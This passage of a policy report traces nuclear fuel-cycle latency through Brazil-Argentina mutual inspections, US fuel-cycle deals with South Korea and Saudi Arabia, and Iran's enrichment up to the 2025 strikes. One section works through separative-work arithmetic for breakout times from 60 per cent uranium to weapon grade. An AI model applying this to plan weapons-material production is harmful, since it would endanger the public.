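In March 1985 the new Argentine president, Raúl Alfonsín, went further and proposed that the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants. The idea had come from an American congressman, Paul Findley, who visited both capitals in August 1977 to argue that mutual inspections outside the NPT could ease suspicion abroad. Brazil had dismissed it at once, but Argentina had kept raising it. José Sarney, who became Brazil's first civilian president in two decades that spring, also declined. He had not won an election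 and depended on the goodwill of the armed forces. In the month before his first meeting with Alfonsín, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

The two presidents met at the Iguaçu Falls in November 1985. They visited the Itaipu dam together at Alfonsín's request, which signalled that Argentina considered the old dispute closed. They declared their nuclear programmes purely peaceful and set up a working group on nuclear policy, which was as close to inspections as Brazil was willing to go.

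In August 1986 *Folha* reported that the Brazilian air force had drilled two deep shafts at Cachimbo, in the Amazon region, for testing nuclear explosives. Brazil gave Argentina an unsigned note describing the shafts as storage for nuclear waste. Adolfo Saracho, who handled nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, recalled that his government asked for nothing more because relations were so good by then.

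Alfonsín invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu in July 1987, giving an outsider access to the plant for the first time. Before Brazil announced its own success with enrichment that year, Sarney sent a personal envoy, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín. In April 1988 Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Aramar, and the two presidents turned the working group into a permanent commission. Sarney saw the Argentine reprocessing facility at Ezeiza that November. The head of Brazil's nuclear commission, Rex Nazareth, had advised Sarney against opening Brazilian plants in return, because he correctly expected that one visit would lead to demands for more.

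### The joint inspectorate

Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor won the presidencies of Argentina and Brazil in 1989 after promising to bring down inflation. Finance officials in both countries regarded the nuclear programmes as an expense that also deterred foreign investors. In September 1990 Collor went to Cachimbo and ceremonially closed the test shaft, whose purpose the Brazilian government had denied until then. Two months later he and Menem announced a common system for accounting for nuclear material and inspecting it.

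In July 1991 the two countries signed an agreement in Guadalajara, Mexico, that limited them to peaceful uses of nuclear energy and banned nuclear explosive devices of any kind, including those described as peaceful. It also created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), with headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. On 13 December 1991 the two governments, ABACC and the IAEA signed a further agreement that brought in international inspectors. It entered into force on 4 March 1994, according to the IAEA (2026). Both countries put the treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America into effect in 1994. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had already accepted the inspections it requires.

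Operators of nuclear plants in both countries record the uranium and plutonium they hold, receive and ship, and report the figures to their national authority, which passes them to ABACC. Like IAEA inspectors in Japan, ABACC's inspectors check the figures against the material by counting and weighing items, taking samples for analysis, and examining the seals and cameras that earlier teams installed. Inspectors from each country visit the other's plants. Most of them work for nuclear bodies at home and join ABACC for particular missions, so an inspector may spend the rest of the year in a plant like the one being inspected.

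Each government appoints two of the four members of the commission that oversees ABACC, and the two countries take turns heading its secretariat. IAEA and ABACC inspectors usually inspect together and share some equipment, but each agency draws its own conclusions. Each government has a practical reason to cooperate, since obstructing the other's inspectors would invite the same treatment of its own.

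These inspections mainly verify material that the two governments have declared. They are less suited to finding hidden plants like those both countries built in the 1980s. The IAEA's Additional Protocol is supposed to fill that gap. ABACC's *Impact of the application of integrated safeguards in the pressurized water reactors* (2026) describes the protocol's purpose as allowing the IAEA to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

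### Whether either country wanted a bomb

Scholars disagree about how dangerous the rivalry was. In one account, associated with João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan, each country developed nuclear technology as a hedge against the other, and by 1976 strategists on both sides had concluded that their rival could make a weapon. In this view, the two countries began to cooperate because Argentina, after an economic collapse and defeat by Britain in the Falklands War of 1982, could no longer compete and needed a settlement with a stronger Brazil.

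The opposing account holds that neither government feared the other enough to want a weapon. Hymans attributes Argentina's restraint to the outlook of its leaders, who were proud of their country and resented foreign controls but did not see their neighbours as mortal enemies. The researchers behind the Rio conference also favour this account. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) describes a political rivalry that never developed into a nuclear one. The American intelligence record also fits this account. Although the CIA judged that both countries had strong incentives to build weapons, it came to report that neither had a programme to do so.

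The evidence that Argentina's leaders did not seek a bomb is fairly strong. Spektor finds no sign that anyone with real power there considered a weapons programme, although after losing the Falklands military officers did discuss how useful nuclear weapons would have been. Brazil is a harder case. Some officers openly favoured a bomb, though they never won the argument, and Mallea and colleagues suggest that some of this talk was meant to weaken Sarney. But someone in the air force thought a test important enough to drill a shaft for it at Cachimbo. The explanation that the shaft was for storing waste is hard to believe, since disposing of reactor waste was not the air force's job. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's nuclear commission, thought the shaft might have been the initiative of one service or group preparing for an indefinite future.

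That is probably the best interpretation, and it means Brazil's air force was hedging even if the country's presidents were not. This reading is tentative, because documents on the parallel programme are scarce and the witnesses in Rio had reputations to protect. Participants at a 1996 workshop treated the Cachimbo revelations as a serious worry for officials and scientists in both countries, but by 2012 the Argentine witnesses remembered being surprised mainly that Brazil had let the information leak.

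### Resende and the hidden centrifuges

Brazil kept the technology. Its 1988 constitution restricts nuclear activity to peaceful purposes but allows enrichment, and the navy's centrifuges became the basis of a commercial plant at Resende in Rio de Janeiro state. The plant supplies some of the low-enriched fuel for Brazil's power reactors. In *Influence without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) counts Brazil, Germany and Japan as latent states. Unlike Japan, Brazil has no large stock of separated plutonium, so it would have to enrich uranium much further than it does now to build a weapon. Argentina's capacity shrank more. Its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu stood idle for years, and the government reopened it on a small scale in 2015.

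Brazil's first export of enriched uranium went to Argentina, its old rival. DefesaNet, a Brazilian defence news site, reports that the state company that runs Resende agreed to sell four tons of uranium dioxide powder, enriched to between 1.9 and 3.1 per cent, for a reactor north of Buenos Aires. The sale was worth $4.5 million.

Brazil's relations with the IAEA were more difficult. In 2004, before the Resende plant opened, inspectors found that the operator had hidden the centrifuges behind panels. Brazil said that the design was a trade secret. The agency did not need to know how the machines worked, only that nobody could rearrange the pipes between them to make highly enriched uranium, or draw material off before it passed a measuring point. Some foreign experts suspected that Brazil was hiding the origin of its technology, which is plausible given the purchase of European parts and blueprints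 in the 1980s. After months of negotiation, the two sides agreed that inspectors could examine the pipes and valves around the centrifuges while the machines stayed largely covered. The plant opened in 2006.

Brazil has also long refused the Additional Protocol. Its National Defence Strategy of 2008 said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-armed states made progress towards disarmament. Brazilian officials argue that their country already accepts more inspection than most, since two agencies check its plants. This argument had some success in 2011, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear export controls, made the protocol a condition for buying enrichment technology but accepted the Argentine-Brazilian arrangement as a substitute for the time being.

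Most other states have accepted the protocol, which weakens Brazil's position. A second set of inspectors checking the same declared material provides less assurance than the right to look elsewhere, and Brazil once concealed an enrichment plant. But no one has produced evidence of hidden nuclear work in Brazil since it opened its plants to inspection.

### Fuel for a submarine

The navy never gave up the nuclear submarine project for which it had developed centrifuges. Since 2008 France has helped Brazil build submarines, but only with the non-nuclear parts. Brazil is designing the reactor for its first nuclear-powered submarine, the *Álvaro Alberto*, and intends to make the fuel in its own plants. Superinteressante's *O poder dos submarinos nucleares* reports that none of the countries with nuclear submarines would help with the nuclear part of the project, and that in 2023 Brazil was again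 trying to persuade France to share the technology for connecting a reactor to a submarine's turbine and generator.

The NPT does not forbid countries without nuclear weapons from using nuclear fuel in submarines. But inspectors cannot routinely inspect fuel in a submarine at sea, and a navy that considers its reactor secret will not want to show them the fuel on land either. A government could in theory claim that uranium was in a submarine and use it for a weapon. Article 13 of the four-party agreement therefore requires Brazil to agree on special procedures for such material with the IAEA. No country has yet completed an arrangement of this kind, although Australia has been negotiating one under a similar clause in its safeguards agreement.

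Brazil told the agency in December 2021 that it wanted to begin talks and submitted a proposal in May 2022. IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024) describes the negotiations since then. In late 2022 the agency put forward its own ideas for protecting secret information while showing that no one had diverted the fuel. In September 2024 Brazil supplied updated design information for a prototype reactor it is building on land. That month inspectors from both agencies visited the site and tested a procedure for checking the design without learning classified details. The director general expected technical consultations to continue "for the foreseeable future". InDepthNews reported after October 2025 that the Brazilian and Australian negotiations were both unfinished.

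The submarine is far from ready, so the delay has had little practical effect so far. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, visited Aramar in August 2026 and promised money to complete it, three months after his government cut 4.4 billion reais from the defence budget. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행*, a South Korean account based on *Folha*, gives a target of 2037 and reports that Lula linked the submarine to Brazil's standing beside the members of the UN Security Council. A month later, Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*, put the date at 2038, thirteen years late, and reported that the navy wanted another $194 million a year. The navy's nuclear programme is already the largest item of Brazilian military spending, and the navy says the money has improved its mastery of the fuel cycle, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Programa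 nuclear da Marinha lidera gasto militar brasileiro* (2026). The project pays for the skills and equipment that give Brazil its latency, even if the submarine never sails.

### What denial and mutual inspection achieved

With some important qualifications, the evidence supports the view that foreign suppliers slowed the two programmes without stopping them, and that the assurance which mattered came from a rival with equal access.

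Denial did not stop either country from enriching uranium. Argentina announced success five years after the American law of 1978, and Brazil nine years after it. Denial also made Brazil's program harder to monitor, because the German plants would have been under safeguards from the start, while the military laboratories that replaced them were not. A defender of the American policy could reply that the West German deal would have given Brazil a much larger fuel industry, including reprocessing, which a later government could have used to make weapons.

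How much denial slowed the programmes is harder to judge. Brazil announced its parallel programme about eight years after starting it, and took almost twenty more to open an industrial plant. Foreign restrictions must have contributed, but both countries also had debt crises and very high inflation in the 1980s, and both cut nuclear budgets. Foreign governments have also refused to help with the submarine's reactor, but the navy attributes the latest delay to a shortage of funds.

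The slow progress helped reassure Brazil, which took the news about Pilcaniyeu calmly because the plant was too small and short of electricity to supply a weapons programme. Mallea and colleagues leave open how Brazil would have reacted to an Argentine plant of industrial size. If suppliers helped keep the plants small, they also helped keep the neighbours calm, even though their pressure had driven the work into secrecy.

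By the time Brazil and Argentina agreed to mutual inspection in 1991, they had settled their dispute over the dam, given each other advance notice of their announcements and shown each other their secret plants. ABACC turned this existing confidence into a lasting arrangement that would survive a change of president. It could hardly have created that confidence, because Brazil refused inspections for as long as it distrusted their consequences. The two countries also had some help from the United States. An American congressman suggested the scheme, and once US officials saw that pressure was failing, they supported it and paid for some of the training of Argentine and Brazilian experts.

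Equality between the two countries was probably necessary for an agreement. Ricupero recalled that Brazil's nuclear establishment resisted any agreement while Argentina was ahead, and that after Brazil's own announcement in 1987 it was "as if we had tied the game". Neither side then had to accept both inspection and permanent inferiority. That condition would be difficult to meet between a country at the AI frontier and one behind it.

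Mutual inspection reassured Brazil and Argentina more than anyone else. The United States, the IAEA and foreign suppliers also wanted international inspectors, and the disputes over Resende, the Additional Protocol and submarine fuel have all been between Brazil and outsiders. Argentina could be confident about Brazil because Argentine officials knew Brazil's nuclear staff and plants, and because Argentina had already decided that Brazil was not an enemy. Governments without that history have had to rely on what inspectors could verify.

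## South Korea and Saudi Arabia: asking Washington for fuel-cycle rights

South Korea has wanted the same freedom to make and recycle nuclear fuel that the United States gave Japan in 1988. It has a treaty alliance with Washington, 26 power reactors and, since November 2025, a written American promise of support. But a year later it still had no permission to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Saudi Arabia, which has no power reactors, signed an agreement in July 2026 that could lead to an enrichment plant on its territory.

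### Park's weapons programme and the French plant

In 1969 President Richard Nixon told Asian allies that they would have to supply most of the manpower for their own defence, and in 1971 the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee doubted that American protection would last. His government started a secret nuclear weapons programme and negotiated to buy a reprocessing plant from a French company.

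India's nuclear test in May 1974, with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, made American officials look harder at such purchases. They pressed South Korea to ratify the NPT, which it did in April 1975, and then to give up the French plant. They warned that buying the plant would put the alliance at risk and might block American loans for Kori 2, a power reactor South Korea wanted to buy from Westinghouse. They also offered more help with civilian nuclear technology if Seoul complied. Park cancelled the plant in January 1976. Some weapons research seems to have continued until Chun Doo-hwan, who took power after Park's assassination in 1979, closed it down.

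These threats worked because South Korea relied on the United States for both its defence and its reactor finance. The plant was also easy to give up because it existed only as a contract. A year later, Carter let Japan open a plant that was already built.

### The 1992 declaration and the 2004 disclosures

In January 1992 the two Koreas signed a joint declaration renouncing nuclear weapons and agreeing not to possess enrichment or reprocessing plants. The United States had just removed its own nuclear weapons from the South. South Korea had accepted a stricter limit than the NPT's or any that Japan had agreed to. North Korea broke the declaration, tested a weapon in 2006 and later called the agreement void. The South has never formally withdrawn from it.

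South Korea brought the Additional Protocol into force in 2004, which required it to tell the IAEA more about its nuclear research. That August it disclosed that government scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of roughly 10 per cent uranium-235 and up to 77 per cent. It also emerged that scientists had separated less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s. The government said the researchers had acted without its knowledge. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report the country to the UN Security Council.

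The amounts were a tiny fraction of a significant quantity, and they came to light through stronger inspection, as intended. But the scientists had done work that South Korea had promised to declare, and some of their uranium was close to weapon grade, so Seoul could no longer claim a clean record since the 1970s.

### The 2015 agreement

When its 1970s nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States came up for renewal, South Korea asked for the right to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. It wanted a secure fuel supply for its reactors and a way to deal with the spent fuel filling its storage sites. The negotiations took four and a half years, and the new agreement took effect in November 2015. *S. Korea, US ratify new civilian nuclear pact* (2015) reported that it stopped short of granting the permission Seoul had sought.

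South Korea's nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium covered by the agreement only to below 20 per cent uranium-235, and only if both governments consent in writing after consulting in a joint high-level commission. The commission also considers what to do with spent fuel. South Korean researchers favoured pyroprocessing, which uses molten salt and an electric current to separate spent fuel and leaves the plutonium mixed with other elements. They argued that the mixture was harder to use in a weapon, but Washington regards pyroprocessing as a form of reprocessing.

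In 2015 the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, quoted the US government's assessment that the agreement "contains pathways" toward a "possible" decision to give advance consent. The agreement made only one immediate concession on reprocessing, and it was small. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Republic of Korea Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, South Korea may send spent fuel overseas for reprocessing into mixed-oxide fuel, though it had no plans to do so. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, complains that the commission has not met since 2018 and wants the agreement rewritten on the Japanese model.

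Koreans had a further grievance in 2015 because the United States was negotiating a deal that would let Iran enrich uranium. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) thought the complaint common enough to include in a list of questions about the agreement, asking why Washington would allow Japan and Iran to enrich but not South Korea.

### What Trump promised in 2025

President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae Myung in South Korea on 29 October 2025, and the two governments published the results two weeks later. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with the existing 123 agreement and subject to American law. The commitment on nuclear-powered attack submarines is firmer: the United States "has given approval" for South Korea to build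 them. Washington had promised to back a negotiation on fuel, but the rules of the 2015 123 agreement still applied.

Even so, Davenport (2025) points out in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing* that the promise reversed a long American policy of refusal. It was part of a much larger deal in which South Korea committed $350 billion in investment and the United States lowered tariffs.

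Delegations held the first formal round of negotiations in Seoul in early June 2026. On 30 October, a senior South Korean presidential official said that follow-up talks were on hold, with no second round scheduled (The Korea Times, *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action*, 2026). The commitments on security and investment are not legally conditional on each other, but South Korea's National Security Office has acknowledged that delays in investment projects have held up the security talks (Ji, *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, 2026). A separate dispute over Coupang, a US-based online retailer that does most of its business in South Korea, has probably slowed the talks too.

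American officials sounded friendly in October but offered nothing new, and Washington has not let South Korea make its own fuel. On the 29th, an official told reporters in Seoul that there were "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing, but that these would need further discussions under the 123 agreement and that "a lot of issues" remained (Korea JoongAng Daily, *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*). The same official did call Korean companies "almost mandatory" partners in America's own nuclear expansion (Park 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*).

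The approval for submarines is also incomplete. The 2015 agreement bars South Korea from using the material it covers for any military purpose. Eliot Kang, who used to run non-proliferation policy at the State Department, said in June that supplying American fuel would need a separate agreement and congressional support (Lee 2026, *Long road ahead for Korea-US nuclear sub cooperation, says ex-US official*). South Korea now plans to make the submarine fuel itself from imported uranium enriched to 20 per cent or less, but by November it had not named a supplier (Cho, *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*). It held its first technical talks with the IAEA in October, under a clause like the one Brazil is using.

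### The Saudi agreement

American and Saudi officials had negotiated for more than a decade, mostly over American demands that Saudi Arabia accept the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing. Saudi Arabia rejected both conditions, which American non-proliferation specialists together call the "gold standard". The United Arab Emirates agreed in 2009 to give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both conditions for Saudi Arabia, and the two governments announced a signed agreement on 22 July 2026.

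The US Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) described exports, jobs and high non-proliferation standards but did not mention enrichment. The published text of the agreement, however, includes a clause, quoted by the Arms Control Association (2026), under which uranium covered by the agreement "may be enriched if the parties agree in writing" after they complete a two-year joint study. Enrichment could go to 5 per cent uranium-235, and to 20 per cent after a further study. Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes most of the work needed to reach weapon grade.

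Other terms are known only from press reports. If the study favours enrichment, an American company would build and run the plant as a "black box", keeping the centrifuge technology from Saudi staff. If it does not, Saudi Arabia could not enrich on its own or with another country for ten years. The administration gave Congress two classified side letters, which may contain these terms. *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that Saudi Arabia would be free to enrich once the ten years ended. On that reading, the United States has postponed an independent Saudi programme without ruling one out.

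On 23 July, the day after the announcement, Trump wrote that the agreement was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. He also wrote that the kingdom "will NOT be enriching Uranium", according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Neither statement matches the text, which provides for a study of enrichment and has no condition about Israel. The administration sent the agreement to Congress unchanged on 24 August. White House officials still say cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins the accords (AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026)). Trump could enforce this condition by withholding export licences or refusing consent to enrichment, but a later president would not have to do so.

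The US-Saudi nuclear agreement takes effect after a 90-day congressional review unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president could veto. In early December the Senate was about to vote on such a resolution, but Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, thought it unlikely to pass. The agreement was due to take effect later that month.

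Inspection is the weakest part of the Saudi terms. A bilateral safeguards agreement would let IAEA inspectors visit sites used for American-Saudi cooperation at 24 hours' notice. The Arms Control Association finds no sign that it would also let them visit undeclared sites elsewhere, as the Additional Protocol would. A Saudi plant built without American help would probably fall outside the bilateral agreement.

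### Three sets of terms

| | Japan | South Korea | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 1988 | 2015, under renegotiation | 2026, before Congress in early December |
| Enrichment | Allowed; Japan has its own plant | Needs written US consent; below 20 per cent | Needs written US consent after a two-year study; 5 per cent, or up to 20 after another study |
| Reprocessing | US consent in advance, at agreed plants | Needs US consent | Needs US consent |
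| Who would run an enrichment plant | A Japanese company | Seoul wants to run its own | Reportedly an American company |
| Additional Protocol | In force | In force | Not required |

Under the Saudi agreement, the United States might supply enrichment technology, which it has never done for a state without nuclear weapons. Japan received fuel-cycle rights in 1988 but developed its own centrifuges. Given those rights, Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the 2013–15 talks with Seoul, went too far when he told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the Saudi agreement was the first exception in 50 years of 123 agreements.

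Timing explains the difference between Japan and South Korea well, but it fits Saudi Arabia less well. Japan had a working industry by the time Washington settled the terms, so refusal would have meant closing plants, while South Korea had none to close. Saudi Arabia had even less than South Korea, so if timing were decisive, it should have been the easiest of the three to refuse.

A country's value as an ally only partly explains whether Washington grants it fuel-cycle rights. Japan and South Korea both host American bases and rely on American nuclear protection, yet only Japan received advance consent. Concern for the alliance helped Japan keep Tokai, but American officials used South Korea's dependence on the alliance to make it give up the French plant, since a close ally is easier to refuse when it cannot turn elsewhere.

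Saudi Arabia says it could turn to China or Russia instead of the United States. Jun Bong-geun, president of the Korean Nuclear Policy Society, argues that this threat is credible because the kingdom has an independent foreign policy, and that the kingdom can also offer American companies a new reactor market. Al-Monitor (2026) describes a roughly 30-year deal, worth tens of billions of dollars, for Westinghouse reactors. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the agreement by saying "We're not the only show in town" (The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*). South Korea already builds and exports its own reactors, so it cannot offer such a market, and if it enriched its own uranium, it would compete with American fuel suppliers.

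The Arms Control Association doubts that the Saudi threat to turn to Russia or China for enrichment technology was real. Both countries belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines on enrichment exports Saudi Arabia does not meet, and neither has sold it the technology despite years of cooperation. Russia's state nuclear company also prefers to sell fuel along with its reactors. The commercial gain is uncertain too, since no American company has sold India a reactor since Washington made an exception for it in 2008. But American officials either believed in the threat and the market or found them useful as arguments, and that matters more for predicting American behaviour than whether either was sound.

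Washington was willing to discuss enrichment with Saudi Arabia despite fears that the kingdom might seek a weapon. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb his country would follow "as soon as possible", and the administration's own assessment called such statements "concerning". Those fears help to explain why the offer was for a plant run by Americans. If it worked as planned, the plant would give the kingdom fuel but not the ability to enrich by itself, and so little latency unless the kingdom seized the plant or learned the technology from it. South Korea is asking to own and operate its plants, which would bring it much closer to Japan's position. A country without frontier AI could face a similar choice if it hosted a data centre that an American company controlled.

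Three cases are too few to separate these causes. Most likely, commercial interest and rivalry with China and Russia made Washington willing to negotiate, while concern about weapons limited how much control it would hand over. The president also matters a great deal. Nam Sung-wook, a former head of a South Korean security institute, told The Korea Herald that working-level talks would not produce a breakthrough for Seoul and that the American president would have to make a political decision. If so, the permission would last only as long as its political support. A revised Korean agreement must pass the same congressional review as the Saudi one, and the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026.

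US consent for one country also affects the others. The Emirates may reopen their 2009 agreement if a neighbour obtains better terms, and South Korean officials are watching the Saudi case because it could affect their own terms. Yu Ji-hoon, of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, expects that Washington could apply any strict conditions it places on Saudi Arabia to South Korea too.

### Whether talk of a bomb hurts Seoul

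In poll after poll, about seven in ten South Koreans say they want their country to have nuclear weapons. Jun thinks this enthusiasm, more than American reluctance, is the main obstacle to fuel-cycle rights, because it suggests to Washington that the country could turn to weapons at any moment. Kang made a similar point about the submarine talks in June, saying that such views make "things complicated". President Yoon Suk Yeol had gone further than most politicians by suggesting that South Korea might need its own weapons, and in December 2024 the US Energy Department put the country on its list of "sensitive" countries. American diplomats in Seoul later attributed the listing to careless handling of laboratory information, so it is weak evidence that Yoon's remarks hurt South Korea.

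The Saudi agreement is a counterexample, since the crown prince's threat did not prevent it. But Saudi Arabia cannot produce fissile material. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and missiles that could carry a warhead, so the same threat is more alarming from Seoul, which could soon act on it. In April 2023, three months after Yoon first raised the idea of a South Korean bomb in public, the United States agreed to consult South Korea more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the NPT. Talk of a bomb may have helped Seoul obtain reassurance about American protection, but that is different from permission to enrich.

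Public support for a bomb also did not stop Trump from making his promise in 2025, and the South Korean government blames the delays since then on investment. The evidence that talk of a bomb does harm is mainly the judgement of people who have negotiated with Washington or studied it closely. The claim is still plausible, because Seoul needs consent from officials and members of Congress whose main worry is proliferation. Four Democratic senators wrote to Trump in January 2026 to demand strict safeguards in any new Korean agreement.

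Wi Sung-lac, the present government's national security adviser, said in November 2025 that enrichment and reprocessing had purely economic purposes and nothing to do with nuclear potential (Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025)). Countryman thinks such statements are not enough. He advises South Korea to commit unconditionally to the Additional Protocol and to criminalize nuclear research for non-civilian purposes.

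## Iran: a threshold state that was attacked

Iran is the most direct test of whether stopping short of a bomb keeps a state safe. South Korea and Saudi Arabia asked Washington for permission to enrich uranium, but Iran began its enrichment plants in secret and later defended them as its right under the NPT. By June 2025 it had enough highly enriched uranium for about ten bombs but, as far as outsiders know, had not made one. Israel and the United States then bombed the plants, and in February 2026 they went to war with Iran again.

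### From Natanz to 60 per cent

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, with its main halls underground. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders disclosed a second plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Iran has always denied wanting a bomb, but the IAEA concluded in 2015 that it had coordinated work relevant to a nuclear explosive until the end of 2003 and had continued some of it for several years afterwards.

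Some Iranian officials have described the plants as a deterrent in themselves. The former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that it would be "foolhardy" to attack Iran once it had mastered the fuel cycle (quoted in Fuhrmann 2025, *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*). Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a nuclear negotiator, called enrichment a "virtual deterrent" in 2012.

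In July 2015 Iran reached an agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. Iran agreed to enrich uranium only at Natanz, with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges, and to no more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235. It could keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The IAEA gained daily access to the plants and could monitor the manufacture of centrifuges. In return, the other governments lifted many of their sanctions. Critics objected that the main limits would expire after ten or fifteen years.

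President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to abandon its commitments a year later and had dropped them all by February 2021. That April it started enriching uranium to 60 per cent, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel. In 2022 it removed the cameras and other equipment that the IAEA had installed under the agreement, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made.

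The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), published at the end of May, described a programme that was still speeding up. In December 2024 Iran had begun feeding two cascades, or linked groups of centrifuges, at Fordow with uranium enriched to 20 per cent instead of 5. This raised the plant's output of 60 per cent uranium to more than 34 kilograms a month. Iran's stock at that level grew from about 275 kilograms in early February to 409 in mid-May. Iran had said it needed such uranium to make medical isotopes, but the IAEA found only 1.6 kilograms in targets irradiated for that kind of work. As a state without nuclear weapons, Iran had little civilian reason to hold the rest.

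### A breakout calculation

Enrichment becomes easier as the concentration of uranium-235 rises, because there is less uranium-238 left to remove. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent enrichment there are 19, and at 60 per cent there is less than one.

Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, the separative work is

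P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in the product, waste and feed. The table applies this formula to one significant quantity, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 per cent in the waste.

| Enrichment level | Uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom | Separative work for 25 kg of uranium-235 | Share of the work to reach 90 per cent |
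|---|---|---|---|
| Natural (0.7%) | 140 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 19 | 3,600 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 4 | 4,790 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 0.7 | 5,220 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 5,360 SWU | 100% |

The same arithmetic gives a breakout time of about a year under the 2015 limits. Iran's oldest centrifuges each did about 0.9 SWU a year, so the 5,060 that the agreement allowed could do about 4,550. The enriched uranium Iran could keep already represented about 940 SWU, which left about 4,400, or just under twelve months of work.

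By June 2025 Iran had done most of the enrichment work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. In the September edition of *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent on 13 June, the day the strikes began. A significant quantity at that level is about 42 kilograms of uranium, so Iran had about 10.6 significant quantities. This is the source of the common statement that Iran had enough for ten weapons.

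To take the uranium to 90 per cent quickly, Iran would probably have left more uranium-235 in the waste. If the waste were at 20 per cent, each bomb would need about 49 kilograms of the 60 per cent material, and the stock would be enough for nine bombs. Enriching the material for each bomb would take only about 62 SWU. The 350 advanced centrifuges already making 60 per cent uranium at Fordow could do that in about two weeks, assuming 5 SWU a year from each. All ten cascades of that type installed there, about 1,740 centrifuges, could do it in under three days and process the whole stock in less than four weeks. These are minimum times, since Iran would also have had to reconfigure the cascades and let them settle.

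At that point IAEA inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily, so they would probably have noticed. But other governments would have had only days to respond, and a government unwilling to rely on so little time had a reason to attack before Iran made any decision. A state that shortened its AI scale-up time would likewise give its rivals less warning.

### What remained to be done for a usable bomb

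Iran would still have had to turn the weapon-grade gas into metal, cast and machine a core, and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. It would also have needed a neutron source to start the chain reaction at the right moment. A missile warhead must also be small and able to survive re-entry. American officials generally estimated that a crude device would take some months and a missile warhead a year or more.

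Iran had begun some of these steps. Its pre-2003 work covered parts of weapon design, and it had a large missile force. It had also installed equipment for making uranium metal at Isfahan, although the IAEA confirmed in May 2025 that Iran had put no nuclear material into it. So Iran came much closer than Japan to meeting Levite and Dalton's definition of a threshold state. American intelligence agencies nonetheless told Congress in March 2025 that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not restarted the programme he suspended in 2003. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, claimed when the strikes began that Iran had recently taken steps towards making a weapon.

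### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran told the agency that it intended to open another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to examine it on 13 June, but Israel attacked that morning.

Israeli aircraft bombed nuclear and military sites for twelve days and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American forces attacked Fordow and Natanz with bombs designed to reach buried targets and also struck Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

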